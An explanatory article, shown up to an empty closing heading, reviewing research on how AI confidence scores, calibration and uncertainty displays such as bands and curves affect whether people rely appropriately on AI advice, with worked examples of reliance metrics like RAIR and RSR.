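# Showing AI uncertainty and the likelihood of being correct so that people rely on AI appropriately

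## What does it mean to trust an AI appropriately?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist may read a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer may see a program's verdict on an applicant before deciding. Because the advice is sometimes wrong, the person has to judge in each case whether to take it. Most of the evidence on how people make this judgement comes from experiments with small tasks whose right answers the experimenters know.

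In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. Workers saw eight facts about each stranger, such as age, occupation and marital status. The profiles came from 1994 census records, so the right answers were known. Workers could receive advice from a machine-learning model that was right on about 84% of profiles.

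Suppose a participant sees the profile of a married executive aged 50 and first guesses that he earns less than $50,000, but the AI predicts that he earns more. If the participant changes their answer to match, they have relied on the AI. Reliance is observable behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, the belief that the AI will help when the participant is unsure and has something to lose. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option available.

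If the executive earns more than $50,000, keeping the first answer would be underreliance, or rejecting correct advice. If he earns less, switching would be overreliance, or following wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Nobody can always follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, because people learn the right answer only after they decide. At most, they have a sense of the odds. Correctness likelihood is the chance that the AI, or the person, is right on a given case. Suppose that on similar cases the AI is right eight times in ten and the person six times in ten. Following the AI is then the better bet, but two times in ten it will be counted as overreliance. Because the usual definition is based on outcomes, experiments record some reasonable decisions as bad reliance.

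People are paired with AI in the hope of complementary performance, where the two together are more accurate than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues treat this as the test of whether a group of people relied on AI appropriately. Whether it can be achieved depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. If the mistakes are random, participants can't spot them from a profile, and they do best by always siding with whichever of the two is more accurate on average. If the mistakes follow a pattern, such as when a model is often wrong about self-employed people, a person may be able to catch them.

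### Calibration and discrimination

An obvious way to help the participant is to state the odds that the AI is correct. Zhang and colleagues told some participants how many times out of ten the model's prediction was correct for similar people. A figure like that is the AI's confidence, its own estimate of how likely it is to be correct. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that about 90 of every 100 predictions made at 90% confidence are correct. If only 60 are correct, the AI is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions at each confidence level.

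An AI could be right on 70% of profiles and show "70%" confidence on every one. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help the participant decide when to follow it, because the figure would be the same whether the advice was right or wrong. Such an AI lacks discrimination in the statistical sense, meaning that it does not give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

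A second AI is also right on 70 profiles in 100, but it reports 90% confidence on 50 of them and 50% on the other 50. It gets 45 of the first group and 25 of the second right, so it is as well calibrated as the AI that always says 70%. A participant who would be right 60% of the time alone can follow the second AI when it reports 90% and use their own judgement on the rest. They would then get 45 + 30 = 75 profiles right, compared with 70 for the AI and 60 for the participant alone. Based on stated confidence alone, the participant could do no better with the AI that always says 70% than to follow it every time and get 70 right. The gain from the second AI assumes that the participant is still right 60% of the time on the profiles that the AI finds hard, which may not be true.

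The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

Here C⁺ is the confidence attached to the right answer and C⁻ is the confidence attached to the wrong one. An AI that always reports 70% confidence produces only ties and scores 0.5, no better than random numbers. The other AI scores about 0.74. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that confidence would prove correctness only at a score of 1.

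This score depends only on the order of the confidence values, so an AI can do well on it and still be badly calibrated. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested AI models on medical examination questions and case descriptions. One model, Microsoft-Decision-1, separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.811, but it was markedly overconfident and had an expected calibration error of 33 points.

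The opposite combination, good calibration with weak discrimination, means that avoiding wrong answers requires withholding many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated language model that errs on 25% of its answers and has an AUROC of 0.71, in line with published results. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to bring the error rate down to 5% would also discard 52% of the model's correct answers. That loss becomes negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which, according to the paper, is far above what any method has so far been reported to achieve on knowledge-intensive questions. A person taking advice from such a model will therefore get many wrong answers with high confidence and many right ones with low confidence.

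### Measuring what people do with advice

People may ignore or misread even an excellent confidence figure, so experimenters also have to measure behaviour. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch rate is how often people who first disagreed with the AI change to its answer, which experimenters measure by asking for an answer before and after the advice. Final accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right.

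None of these distinguishes following correct advice from following wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates that do. They exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because an unchanged answer there doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person adopted the AI's advice, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong.

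Suppose a participant and an AI each judge 100 income profiles. They initially agree on 60, and both are right on 50 of those. Of the 40 where they disagree, the AI is right on 25 and the participant on 15, so alone the AI would get 75 right and the participant 65. After seeing the AI's advice, the participant switches to its answer in 15 of the 25 disagreements where the AI is right and in 5 of the 15 where it is wrong. RAIR, the share of those 25 cases where the participant switches to the AI's correct answer, is 15/25, or 60%. RSR, the share of those 15 cases where the participant keeps their own correct answer, is 10/15, or 67%.

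Those rates look respectable, yet the participant finishes with 50 + 15 + 10 = 75 right answers, exactly what the AI would have scored alone. Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for doing better than a more accurate AI, provided nobody changes an answer on which both agreed:

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

IA is the number of disagreements in which the AI is wrong, and CA is the number in which it is right. The left side is the number of wrong AI answers that the participant rejects, and the right side is the number of correct ones they reject. Here both sides equal 10.

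Other participants could face the same 100 profiles and behave quite differently:

| Behaviour in the 40 disagreements | Switch rate | Agreement rate | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 60% | 65% | 0% | 100% |
| Switches selectively, as above | 50% | 80% | 75% | 60% | 67% |
| Switches in 80%, whoever is right | 80% | 92% | 73% | 80% | 20% |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% |

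The participant who switches to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements, regardless of merit, is eight points more accurate than the one who never switches, but cannot tell good advice from bad. The selective participant can to some extent, yet agrees with the AI less often. Agreement with the AI therefore doesn't measure this ability. Final accuracy doesn't either, because the selective participant and the one who accepts everything both score 75%.

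Adding the two rates also shows whether a person distinguishes good advice from bad. Someone who switches to the AI's answer at the same rate whether it is right or wrong has an RAIR equal to that rate and an RSR equal to the remainder, so the two add up to 100%. A sum above 100% means the person switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. The selective participant's sum is 127%.

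### Why a rise in agreement proves little

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out the general case for yes-or-no decisions. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its advice, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which advice the person follows. A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong should expect an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. That figure rises as the person follows more of the advice, reaching 70% for someone who follows all of it. So a display that only makes people more compliant will look like an improvement whenever the AI is better than chance. A display can also look good by luck. Over ten decisions with this AI, a person who picks at random which seven recommendations to follow will be more accurate than the AI about 18% of the time.

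This problem has occurred in experiments. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception. Unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. With a gap that wide, almost anything that leads people to follow the AI more often will raise their accuracy. Showing people the AI's prediction, its accuracy or an explanation did raise final accuracy, but it also made them more likely to accept the AI's predictions whether or not they were correct.

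*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) interprets the same pattern more cautiously. Written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that people had become better at telling the two apart. Sometimes there is a trade-off between RAIR and RSR, and reporting only RAIR would make the result look like a success. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that listed the features behind a prediction, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

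### What people say and what they do

Asking people how far they trust the AI is easier than tracking their decisions, but their answers may not reflect a change in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, once before seeing the AI's advice and once after. About half also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's verdict. When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time without explanations and 38.9% with them (RAIR), a difference of borderline statistical significance. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer about as often without explanations (71.9%) as with them (69.5%) (RSR). Average trust on a seven-point scale was also nearly the same in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40.

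Participants who reported more trust in the AI tended to follow more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong, though both associations were weak. There is no sign here that they were better at judging which advice to follow.

A single rate can easily mislead. In the same study, Schemmer and colleagues read the 72% RSR of the group without explanations as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But that group's two rates add up to only 101%. People who were reluctant to switch, and did so in about 30% of disagreements whether or not the advice was right, would produce about the same two rates. With explanations the sum is 108%, which is at best modest evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong.

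*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a closer link between attitude and behaviour, with scores on a trust questionnaire correlating with following the AI's advice at r = 0.425. That still leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report lower trust, and one said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A designer who aimed for high trust scores might discourage that checking. Schoeffer and colleagues note that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

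### Current practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Sixteen reported final accuracy, 13 overreliance and 8 underreliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance (RAIR), 9 relative self-reliance (RSR), 8 the agreement rate and 8 the switch rate. These counts overstate how often the field measures appropriate reliance, because the review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

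Papers can use the term "overreliance" for different calculations. In the worked example, the participant switches to wrong advice 5 times. The formula that Raees and Papangelis print divides this by all 40 disagreements, giving 12.5%. Schemmer and colleagues' approach divides it by the 15 disagreements in which the participant was initially right, giving 33%. An older approach, which the review calls the traditional view, counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice. This includes the 10 profiles on which both were wrong from the start, giving 15 out of 25 cases of wrong advice, or 60%. The participant's behavior is the same in all three calculations, so comparing overreliance between papers means little without checking the denominators.

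RAIR and RSR also have a drawback, because they require people to answer before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies used a sequence like this. Schemmer and colleagues concede that giving a first answer may anchor people to it, which could explain the low RAIR in their own experiment. In many real jobs, people see the advice together with the case. Lay people or crowd workers made the decisions in 20 of the studies, often on tasks outside their expertise. Most of the tasks also had a single right answer, but there is often no such answer against which to judge a chatbot's open-ended reply.

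## How do people respond to uncertainty shown as a range or a curve?

Some AI advice is a number rather than a yes or a no. A model may predict the rent of an apartment or how many nurses a ward will need next Tuesday. Such predictions are almost never exactly right, so it matters how far off they might be. A designer can show this with a range around the prediction or a curve over all the possible values.

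### Intervals, bands and distributions

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value at a stated rate, such as 95% of the time. When a chart shows a series of predictions, such as one for each day of a month, the intervals form a shaded band around the line of predictions. The width of the band on any day shows the uncertainty, while its vertical position shows only how large the predicted value is.

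A model with a narrow uncertainty band can still perform poorly. Zhou, Arshad and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Uncertainty and Cognitive Load on User Trust*, give the example of two models that predict which water pipes will fail. If a utility company inspects 20% of its pipes by length, it can expect to find 46% to 60% of the failures with the blue model and about 15% to 25% with the red one. The red model's band is narrower, but the top of its range is far below the bottom of the blue model's.

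A predictive distribution covers every possible value, and designers usually draw it as a curve that is highest over the most likely values. The chance that the true value lies between two points is the area under the curve between them. Suppose a model predicts a rent of $2,600 with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The middle 95% of the curve runs from about $2,440 to $2,760 if the standard deviation is $80, and from about $2,110 to $3,090 if it is $250. A curve can also show that the likely values form separate clusters, which an interval does not. If the rent is likely to be near either $2,300 or $2,900, depending on the state of the kitchen, the curve has two peaks, and the apartment will probably not rent for the average of $2,600.

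To decide how far to follow the AI, the reader has to compare its uncertainty with their own. If neither estimate is biased and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate weighted average of the two gives the AI's figure this weight:

w = s_P² / (s_P² + s_A²)

Here s_P is the standard deviation of the person's errors and s_A is that of the AI's. For example, someone might guess $2,200, with a standard deviation of $250, and then see the AI's figure of $2,600. If the AI's standard deviation is $80, its figure should get a weight of 0.91, and the best combined estimate is about $2,563. If the AI's standard deviation is also $250, the weight is 0.5 and the best estimate is $2,400. Few people would do this sum, but the simple rule behind it is that the wider the AI's range, the less the reader should move towards its figure.

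### Choosing between two models

In an earlier experiment by the same research group (Zhou, Bridon and colleagues, 2015, *Be Informed and Be Involved*), 26 people played a water company manager deciding what length of pipe to inspect. Nine were machine-learning researchers, eight were other researchers and nine were administrative staff. In each task they chose between two models, each based on one feature of the pipes, such as their material or the year they were laid. A chart showed the share of failures each model would find for a given length of pipe inspected. Some tasks also showed uncertainty bands, and some showed how closely each model's feature correlated with past failures. After each task, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 9.

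In half of the task designs, the two models' bands overlapped and the better-performing model had the wider band, so participants had to weigh performance against uncertainty. When they saw bands but no correlations, 53% gave low uncertainty as their main reason for choosing a model. When they also saw correlations, high correlation became the most common reason. If the model with the narrower band had the higher correlation, participants made the same choice as before with more confidence (6.94, up from 6.38). If the other model had the higher correlation, they tended to switch to it and were about as confident as before (6.35).

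When the bands were separate, the most common reason people gave for choosing a model was high performance, whether or not correlations were on screen. Average confidence was 7.67 when correlation and performance favoured the same model and 5.78 when they conflicted. The design can't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that uncertainty had no bearing on confidence in any of these tasks, because in the tasks with separate bands the better-performing model also had the narrower band. Someone who cared about both performance and uncertainty would have picked that model and might have named only performance. The 53% who cited low uncertainty are also hard to interpret, because everyone was told to keep the uncertainty of their budget as small as possible.

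The effect of the correlations is clearer. When performance was the only information, every participant named it as the main reason for their choice. When the models' bands overlapped but were hidden, 38% changed their choice once a correlation favoured the weaker model. Yet the performance chart already showed how many failures each model would find, so it isn't clear why the correlation should have outweighed it.

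The group wrote about the subject again later in 2015, in *Investigating User Confidence for Uncertainty Presentation in Predictive Decision Making* (Arshad, Zhou and colleagues), and the 2017 study followed their approach. Zhou, Arshad and colleagues (2016) report in *Correlation for User Confidence in Predictive Decision Making* that people found the choice harder when correlation and performance conflicted. That paper has the same number of participants from each occupation as the 2015 experiment and some identical test statistics, so it looks like a further analysis of the same data rather than a replication.

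### Trust under mental load

In the 2017 study, 42 people chose between pipe models while a simulated assistant recommended a budget. They could accept the recommendation, change it or ignore it. They also had to remember three, five, seven or nine digits during each task, which varied how much attention they had left for the chart. The models came with no bands, separate bands or overlapping bands. After each of 36 tasks, participants rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 9.

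When people in Zhou and colleagues' study had to remember nine digits, they trusted the assistant less if they saw separate uncertainty bands than if they saw none. When they had to remember three digits, they trusted it more with overlapping bands than with separate ones, but the paper reports no significant rise over having no bands. These results support only part of the paper's conclusion that showing uncertainty raises trust when people have attention to spare and lowers it when they don't. Zhou and colleagues also call overlapping bands "ambiguity", where nobody knows the odds, and separate bands "risk", where people do. But overlapping bands contain as much information about the odds as separate ones, and only make it harder to tell which model is better.

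The idea that showing uncertainty can build trust came partly from research on older kinds of automation. Zhou and colleagues cite Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), who found that displaying a driving automation system's uncertainty raised trust ratings and acceptance. But the pipe assistant was designed to give recommendations of average accuracy, and the trust ratings don't show whether people accepted its poor recommendations or corrected them. Similarly, the 2015 experiment recorded how confident people felt about their budgets but did not score the budgets. So neither study shows whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

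### Curves around predicted rents

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, studied how people used a model's predictions. Participants estimated the monthly rent of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from the floor area and number of bedrooms, then saw the model's prediction and could revise their estimate. The final sample had 190 participants, who gave 1,330 pairs of answers. Half were mainly students and researchers recruited in 2020, and half were online workers added in 2023.

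One group saw only the predicted rent. The other four also saw a curve around it, with a different kind for each group: a narrow bell with a standard deviation of $80, a wide bell with a standard deviation of $250, a lopsided curve, and a curve with two peaks. The predictions came from a regression on 75 real listings, but the researchers drew the curves by hand, so the curves did not reflect how uncertain the model was about each apartment.

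People who saw any kind of curve made final estimates that were, on average, $49 closer to the model's prediction than those of people who saw none. That is a small difference, given that the model predicted $2,105 for a one-bedroom apartment and $4,498 for one with four bedrooms. The group that saw the narrow bell curve ended up closest. But differences among the five groups were only borderline significant (p = 0.069), and the groups did not differ significantly in how much people revised their first estimates.

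By the rule above, a wide curve should make people rely on the model less than a narrow one does. It is less obvious that a wide curve should make them rely on it less than no curve does, because someone who sees only a number has to guess how uncertain the model is, and might guess that the uncertainty is greater than $250. Agreeing with the model is defensible even when the curve has two peaks, because the bonus depended on the average distance from the true rent, and the midpoint between two equally likely peaks is a safe way to keep that distance small.

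The narrow curve is more worrying. In a practice round, participants learned that the model had missed the true rents of three apartments by $84, $40 and $510. A miss of $510 should almost never happen with the narrow curve's standard deviation of $80. Three examples are not many, but they fit the wide curves much better, and yet people's estimates were closest to the model's when they saw the narrow curve.

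Experience with machine learning may affect whether people notice the width of the curve. Among the 52 participants with a strong background in it, those who saw the narrow bell revised their estimates the most, while the other curves had about the same effect as no curve. This result is tentative because only nine of these participants saw the narrow bell. Participants with less experience showed no clear pattern. Those with local knowledge, who had lived in or around Cambridge, started with estimates closer to the model's and revised them less, but their final estimates were about as far from the model's as everyone else's.

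The study measured agreement with the model, not accuracy, because the seven apartments were hypothetical and the researchers treated the model's prediction as the true rent when they awarded the bonuses. It therefore doesn't show that the curves improved anybody's estimates. In the 2020 version of the paper, McGrath and colleagues described the curves as a potentially effective tool for "persuading humans to agree with model predictions", but in the final version they recommended caution.

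Other research on advice supports the idea that a range makes a forecast more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one of their studies, people favoured the adviser's forecast more when it came with a confidence interval, though the difference was not always significant. A range may make an adviser seem careful or well informed, which would help a poor adviser as much as a good one. The effect may also depend on how prominent the uncertainty is. McGrath and colleagues report that Leffrang and Müller (2021) found people less willing to follow forecasts of COVID-19 hospital beds when the display made the uncertainty more obvious.

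### Bands in a nurse-scheduling tool

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty bands with 16 healthcare workers, 12 of whom were ward managers or assistant ward managers with long experience of planning shifts. They used a prototype that forecasts how much care a ward will need over the next 30 days and how many staff will be unexpectedly absent.

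Each participant tried three versions. One showed only the forecast line. Another added a 95% band and a button that opened a short guide to reading it. The third, which everyone saw last, also showed how the previous month's forecasts had compared with what happened. The researchers constructed the bands by hand to suit the tasks. With each version, participants had to pick out certain days, such as those when the shift plan needed changing. The F1 scores below are 1 when someone names all the right days and no wrong ones, and 0 when they name no right ones.

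| Version | Days needing action (F1) | Days with least uncertain care demand (F1) | Days with most uncertain absences (F1) | Confidence in decisions (1–7) | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line only | 0.96 | not asked | not asked | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Line and band | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 3.94 | 4.80 |
| Line, band and past forecasts | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4.44 | 5.00 |

Participants could read the forecasts but not the uncertainty. Many looked for the peak or the trough of the band instead of its width. One picked a day as the most uncertain "because the forecast uncertainty indicates a peak there". The mistake persisted even though the explanation stated that a wider area meant a more uncertain forecast. Some participants could not tell the band from the forecast itself. These were professionals working with a standard display, so it would be unsafe to assume that people understand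 a band just because they can see it.

People's confidence in their own decisions fell by about a point when the band appeared, which was the only significant difference in confidence between versions. Their scores on the questionnaire about trust in the system hardly changed, so a drop in confidence is not evidence of a drop in trust.

The band did not visibly harm decisions either, but the test could hardly have detected harm because the interface highlighted the days that needed action, and participants found nearly all of them in every version. Finding a highlighted day is also much easier than deciding how many nurses to schedule for it.

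### When lower confidence is a success

The fall in confidence is appropriate only in cases where people were too sure of themselves. Rollwagen and colleagues warn, though, that showing uncertainty without more support may be counterproductive.

Suppose a planner's staffing decisions turn out well on 90% of days with narrow uncertainty bands and 60% of days with wide ones, and that without the bands she feels 90% sure every day. If she reads the bands correctly, her confidence stays at 90% on the narrow days and drops to 60% on the wide ones. If the bands only make her less confident in general, it might drop to 75% every day. With equal numbers of narrow and wide days, her average confidence matches her overall accuracy of 75% in both cases, but she knows which days to check again only if she reads the bands correctly.

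The nurse study collected only one confidence rating per version, which isn't enough to distinguish these outcomes. The misreadings make the good outcome unlikely, because someone who mistakes the peak of the band for its uncertainty will lose confidence on the busiest days, whether or not the forecast for those days is uncertain. Participants' comments also suggest confusion, and one complained of "far too much information".

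Doubt can still be useful if it makes people think. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a study by Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) in which 17 lay people worked with house-price predictions. Seeing uncertainty appeared to make them reason more deliberately and overrely less on the predictions. The study was small and qualitative, so it is better evidence of how a benefit might arise than of how often it does.

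Several of the shift planners complained that they didn't know what to do with the uncertainty. One suggested planning extra staff for days when the absence forecast was very uncertain. Even a planner who trusts the AI completely should take the width of the range into account. Suppose a ward expects to need 40 hours of nursing on a shift, demand follows a normal distribution, and an hour too few does three times the harm of an hour too many. The best plan then covers demand three times in four. That means staffing for about 41 hours if the standard deviation is 1 hour, but about 47 if it is 11 hours, which adds most of another eight-hour shift.

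People seem able to use uncertainty in this way when the costs are clear. McGrath and colleagues describe a game by Roulston and colleagues (2006) in which players decided when to salt roads ahead of possible snow. Players made more money when the forecast had error bars, and adding explicit probabilities brought no further gain. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) paid people according to how well they timed their departure for a bus. They note that earlier evaluations of transit displays had tested whether people could read the probabilities, not whether they made good decisions. The most consistent results came from quantile dotplots, which replace the curve with dots that each represent an equally likely arrival time.

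There is also some evidence that showing uncertainty improves decisions made with AI predictions. In the first of two online experiments in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), people performed better when they were shown calibrated uncertainty for each case. In a farming game by Greis and colleagues (2016) that depended on weather forecasts, players earned more when they could see the uncertainty, but they did best with a display simpler than the full distribution.

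## Does a confidence score help people know when to rely on the AI?

When the AI's advice is a choice rather than a quantity, a designer can show its uncertainty with a confidence score. People could then follow the AI when the score is high and use their own judgement when it is low. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their income experiment and found that people did use the score this way, but their final answers were no more accurate.

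### Scores changed when people switched

The 72 participants practised on 20 profiles, learning the right answer and the AI's prediction after each guess, and then worked through 40 more for money. For each of these, they gave an answer, saw whatever AI information their group received, and chose whether to submit their own answer or the AI's. A right answer earned five cents and a wrong one cost two. Since the participants were not experts on income, Zhang and colleagues printed a hint beside each fact in a profile. The hint for executives and managers was 5, because about five in ten people in those jobs earned more than $50,000.

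The researchers varied three things, which made eight groups of nine people. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, in the form "correct N times out of 10". Half saw the AI's prediction, while the rest had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without knowing its answer. Half worked with a version of the AI that did not use marital status, and they knew they had this information and the AI did not.

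To get enough uncertain cases, Zhang and colleagues gave each participant eight profiles from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. This selection lowered the AI's accuracy from about 84% to 75%.

Participants who saw no scores switched to the AI's answer about as often when its confidence was high as when it was low. Those who saw scores switched more often overall, and the increase came mainly from profiles where the AI's confidence was above 80%. Below 80% the scores made little difference, although people seemed to switch slightly less when confidence was under 60%. The pattern was the same when people handed the case to the AI without seeing its prediction.

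*Why not both?* (2023) warns that people's confidence in themselves can distort results based on switching and agreement. This general problem could arise here, because someone who still disagrees with the AI on an easy profile may be guessing, and will switch readily whether or not a score is shown. But the participants without scores had equally easy and hard profiles, and their switch rate was flat, so the scores are the most likely cause of the difference.

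Showing participants the AI's confidence scores made no detectable difference to the accuracy of their final answers. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had expected people with the AI to be more accurate than the AI alone, at least when its confidence was low, but even then they were not.

Knowing the stranger's marital status, which the AI did not, didn't help participants. The AI was only about one percentage point less accurate without it, so it probably added little once participants knew the stranger's age, job and education.

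### Explanations did not do the same job

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with an explanation. Nine new participants saw a chart whose bars showed how far each fact about the stranger pushed the prediction towards a high or a low income. The researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen scores and one that had seen only predictions.

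People who saw explanations switched about as often as those who saw only predictions, whatever the AI's confidence. They could have worked out the confidence from the chart, because the bars nearly cancel out when the AI is unsure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people instead checked whether the longest bar made sense. That bar was often for marital status, which looked like a sensible reason to predict a higher income even when the AI was unsure.

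The experiment had nine people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Explanations and scores clearly differed in their effect on switching, but neither made final answers detectably more accurate.

### Why better switching did not mean better answers

This is partly because the scores changed few decisions. They made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was very high, but on those profiles people had usually reached the same answer by themselves. When its confidence was low, people disagreed with the AI more often, but their own answers were still less accurate than the AI's. This was true in every confidence band, though the gap was smaller in the lower ones.

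The profiles that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an alignment of "error boundaries". Error overlap, the extent to which the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases, can cancel the benefit of knowing when the AI is unsure.

Suppose an AI judges 100 profiles. It gets 45 right out of the 50 where its confidence is high, and 30 right out of the 50 where its confidence is low. Anna and Ben each get 65 of the 100 right when they work alone, but not the same 65. Both then use the confidence score as the designer intended, accepting the AI's answer when confidence is high and giving their own when it is low.

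| Who decides | Right on the 50 high-confidence profiles | Right on the 50 low-confidence profiles | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Anna alone | 38 | 27 | 65 |
| Ben alone | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| AI when confident, otherwise Anna | 45 | 27 | 72 |
| AI when confident, otherwise Ben | 45 | 35 | 80 |

Anna does better than her unaided 65 but worse than the AI, and she would have done better by accepting every AI answer regardless of its score. Ben sees the same scores and is no better than Anna overall when working alone, but he beats the AI by five because he is good at the profiles the AI is less accurate on. Anna resembles the participants in the experiment, who were also somewhat worse than the AI when its confidence was low and further behind when its confidence was high.

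Anna might still do better if she could choose case by case between her answer and the AI's. The AI is wrong on 20 of the low-confidence profiles. If 12 of Anna's 27 right answers are among those 20, she could get up to 30 + 12 = 42 of the 50 right. If all 27 are on profiles that the AI also gets right, she can't get more than 30. But the AI reports the same low confidence on all 50 profiles, so Anna can't use the score to decide which of its answers to replace. She would need another clue, such as how sure she is of her own answer.

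The income experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect on accuracy. Later researchers put its best-performing group at 73% accuracy, compared with 75% for the AI. People who are nearly as accurate as the AI can gain only a couple of percentage points by following it more, and 72 participants are too few to detect a gain of that size reliably. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people did not beat the AI than that scores have no effect on accuracy.

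### When people and the AI beat both

The 73% figure comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020). They argue that experiments on AI advice had mostly used AIs that were much more accurate than the participants, which left little chance of complementary performance. They considered even the ten-point gap in the income experiment "borderline", and set out to test people with an AI of about the same ability.

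The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. Two involved judging whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and the third involved answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers chose examples so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The researchers paid a bonus for review scores above 90% to discourage people from simply copying the AI.

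On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for unaided people. Relative to unaided people, their accuracy was about 20% higher on LSAT questions but only about 2% higher on book reviews.

The AI's confidence scores contained useful information. On both kinds of review, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 examples with the highest confidence and on 18 of the other 25. If people were also right on 82% of the lower-confidence beer reviews, they would get 20 or 21 of the 25 right, more than the AI did. Following the AI on the high-confidence beer reviews and their own judgment on the rest would then make them right on 89% overall. Participants scored exactly 89%, but that doesn't prove they worked this way, since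 people may have been less accurate on the lower-confidence reviews.

It also isn't clear that the scores caused the gain. Bansal and colleagues showed a confidence score with every recommendation because they wanted a strong baseline against which to test explanations. Without a group that saw only recommendations, their experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the scores. Zhang and colleagues had such a group and found no gain from scores. The two experiments show that people and an AI working together can outperform either one alone when their abilities complement each other, but they don't show that confidence scores cause this.

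The differences among the three tasks may be due to how often the AI and people made the same mistakes. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, the AI was right on a good number of examples that most unaided people got wrong. The book reviews had fewer such examples, so the AI could help people less.

Explanations again did not improve accuracy beyond what people achieved with scores. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words that supported the AI's verdict, and for the LSAT questions, they were short written arguments. Overall, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

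Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that depended on the AI's confidence. When confidence was high, people saw an explanation for the AI's answer, and when it was low, they also saw one for the next most likely answer. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but accuracy didn't rise significantly. Doing better would have been hard on the beer and book reviews. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was low, so people had to work out which seven answers to reject. Where its confidence was high, it was wrong on only one of 25, and the score didn't help people identify which one.

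### Confidence in a case and accuracy overall

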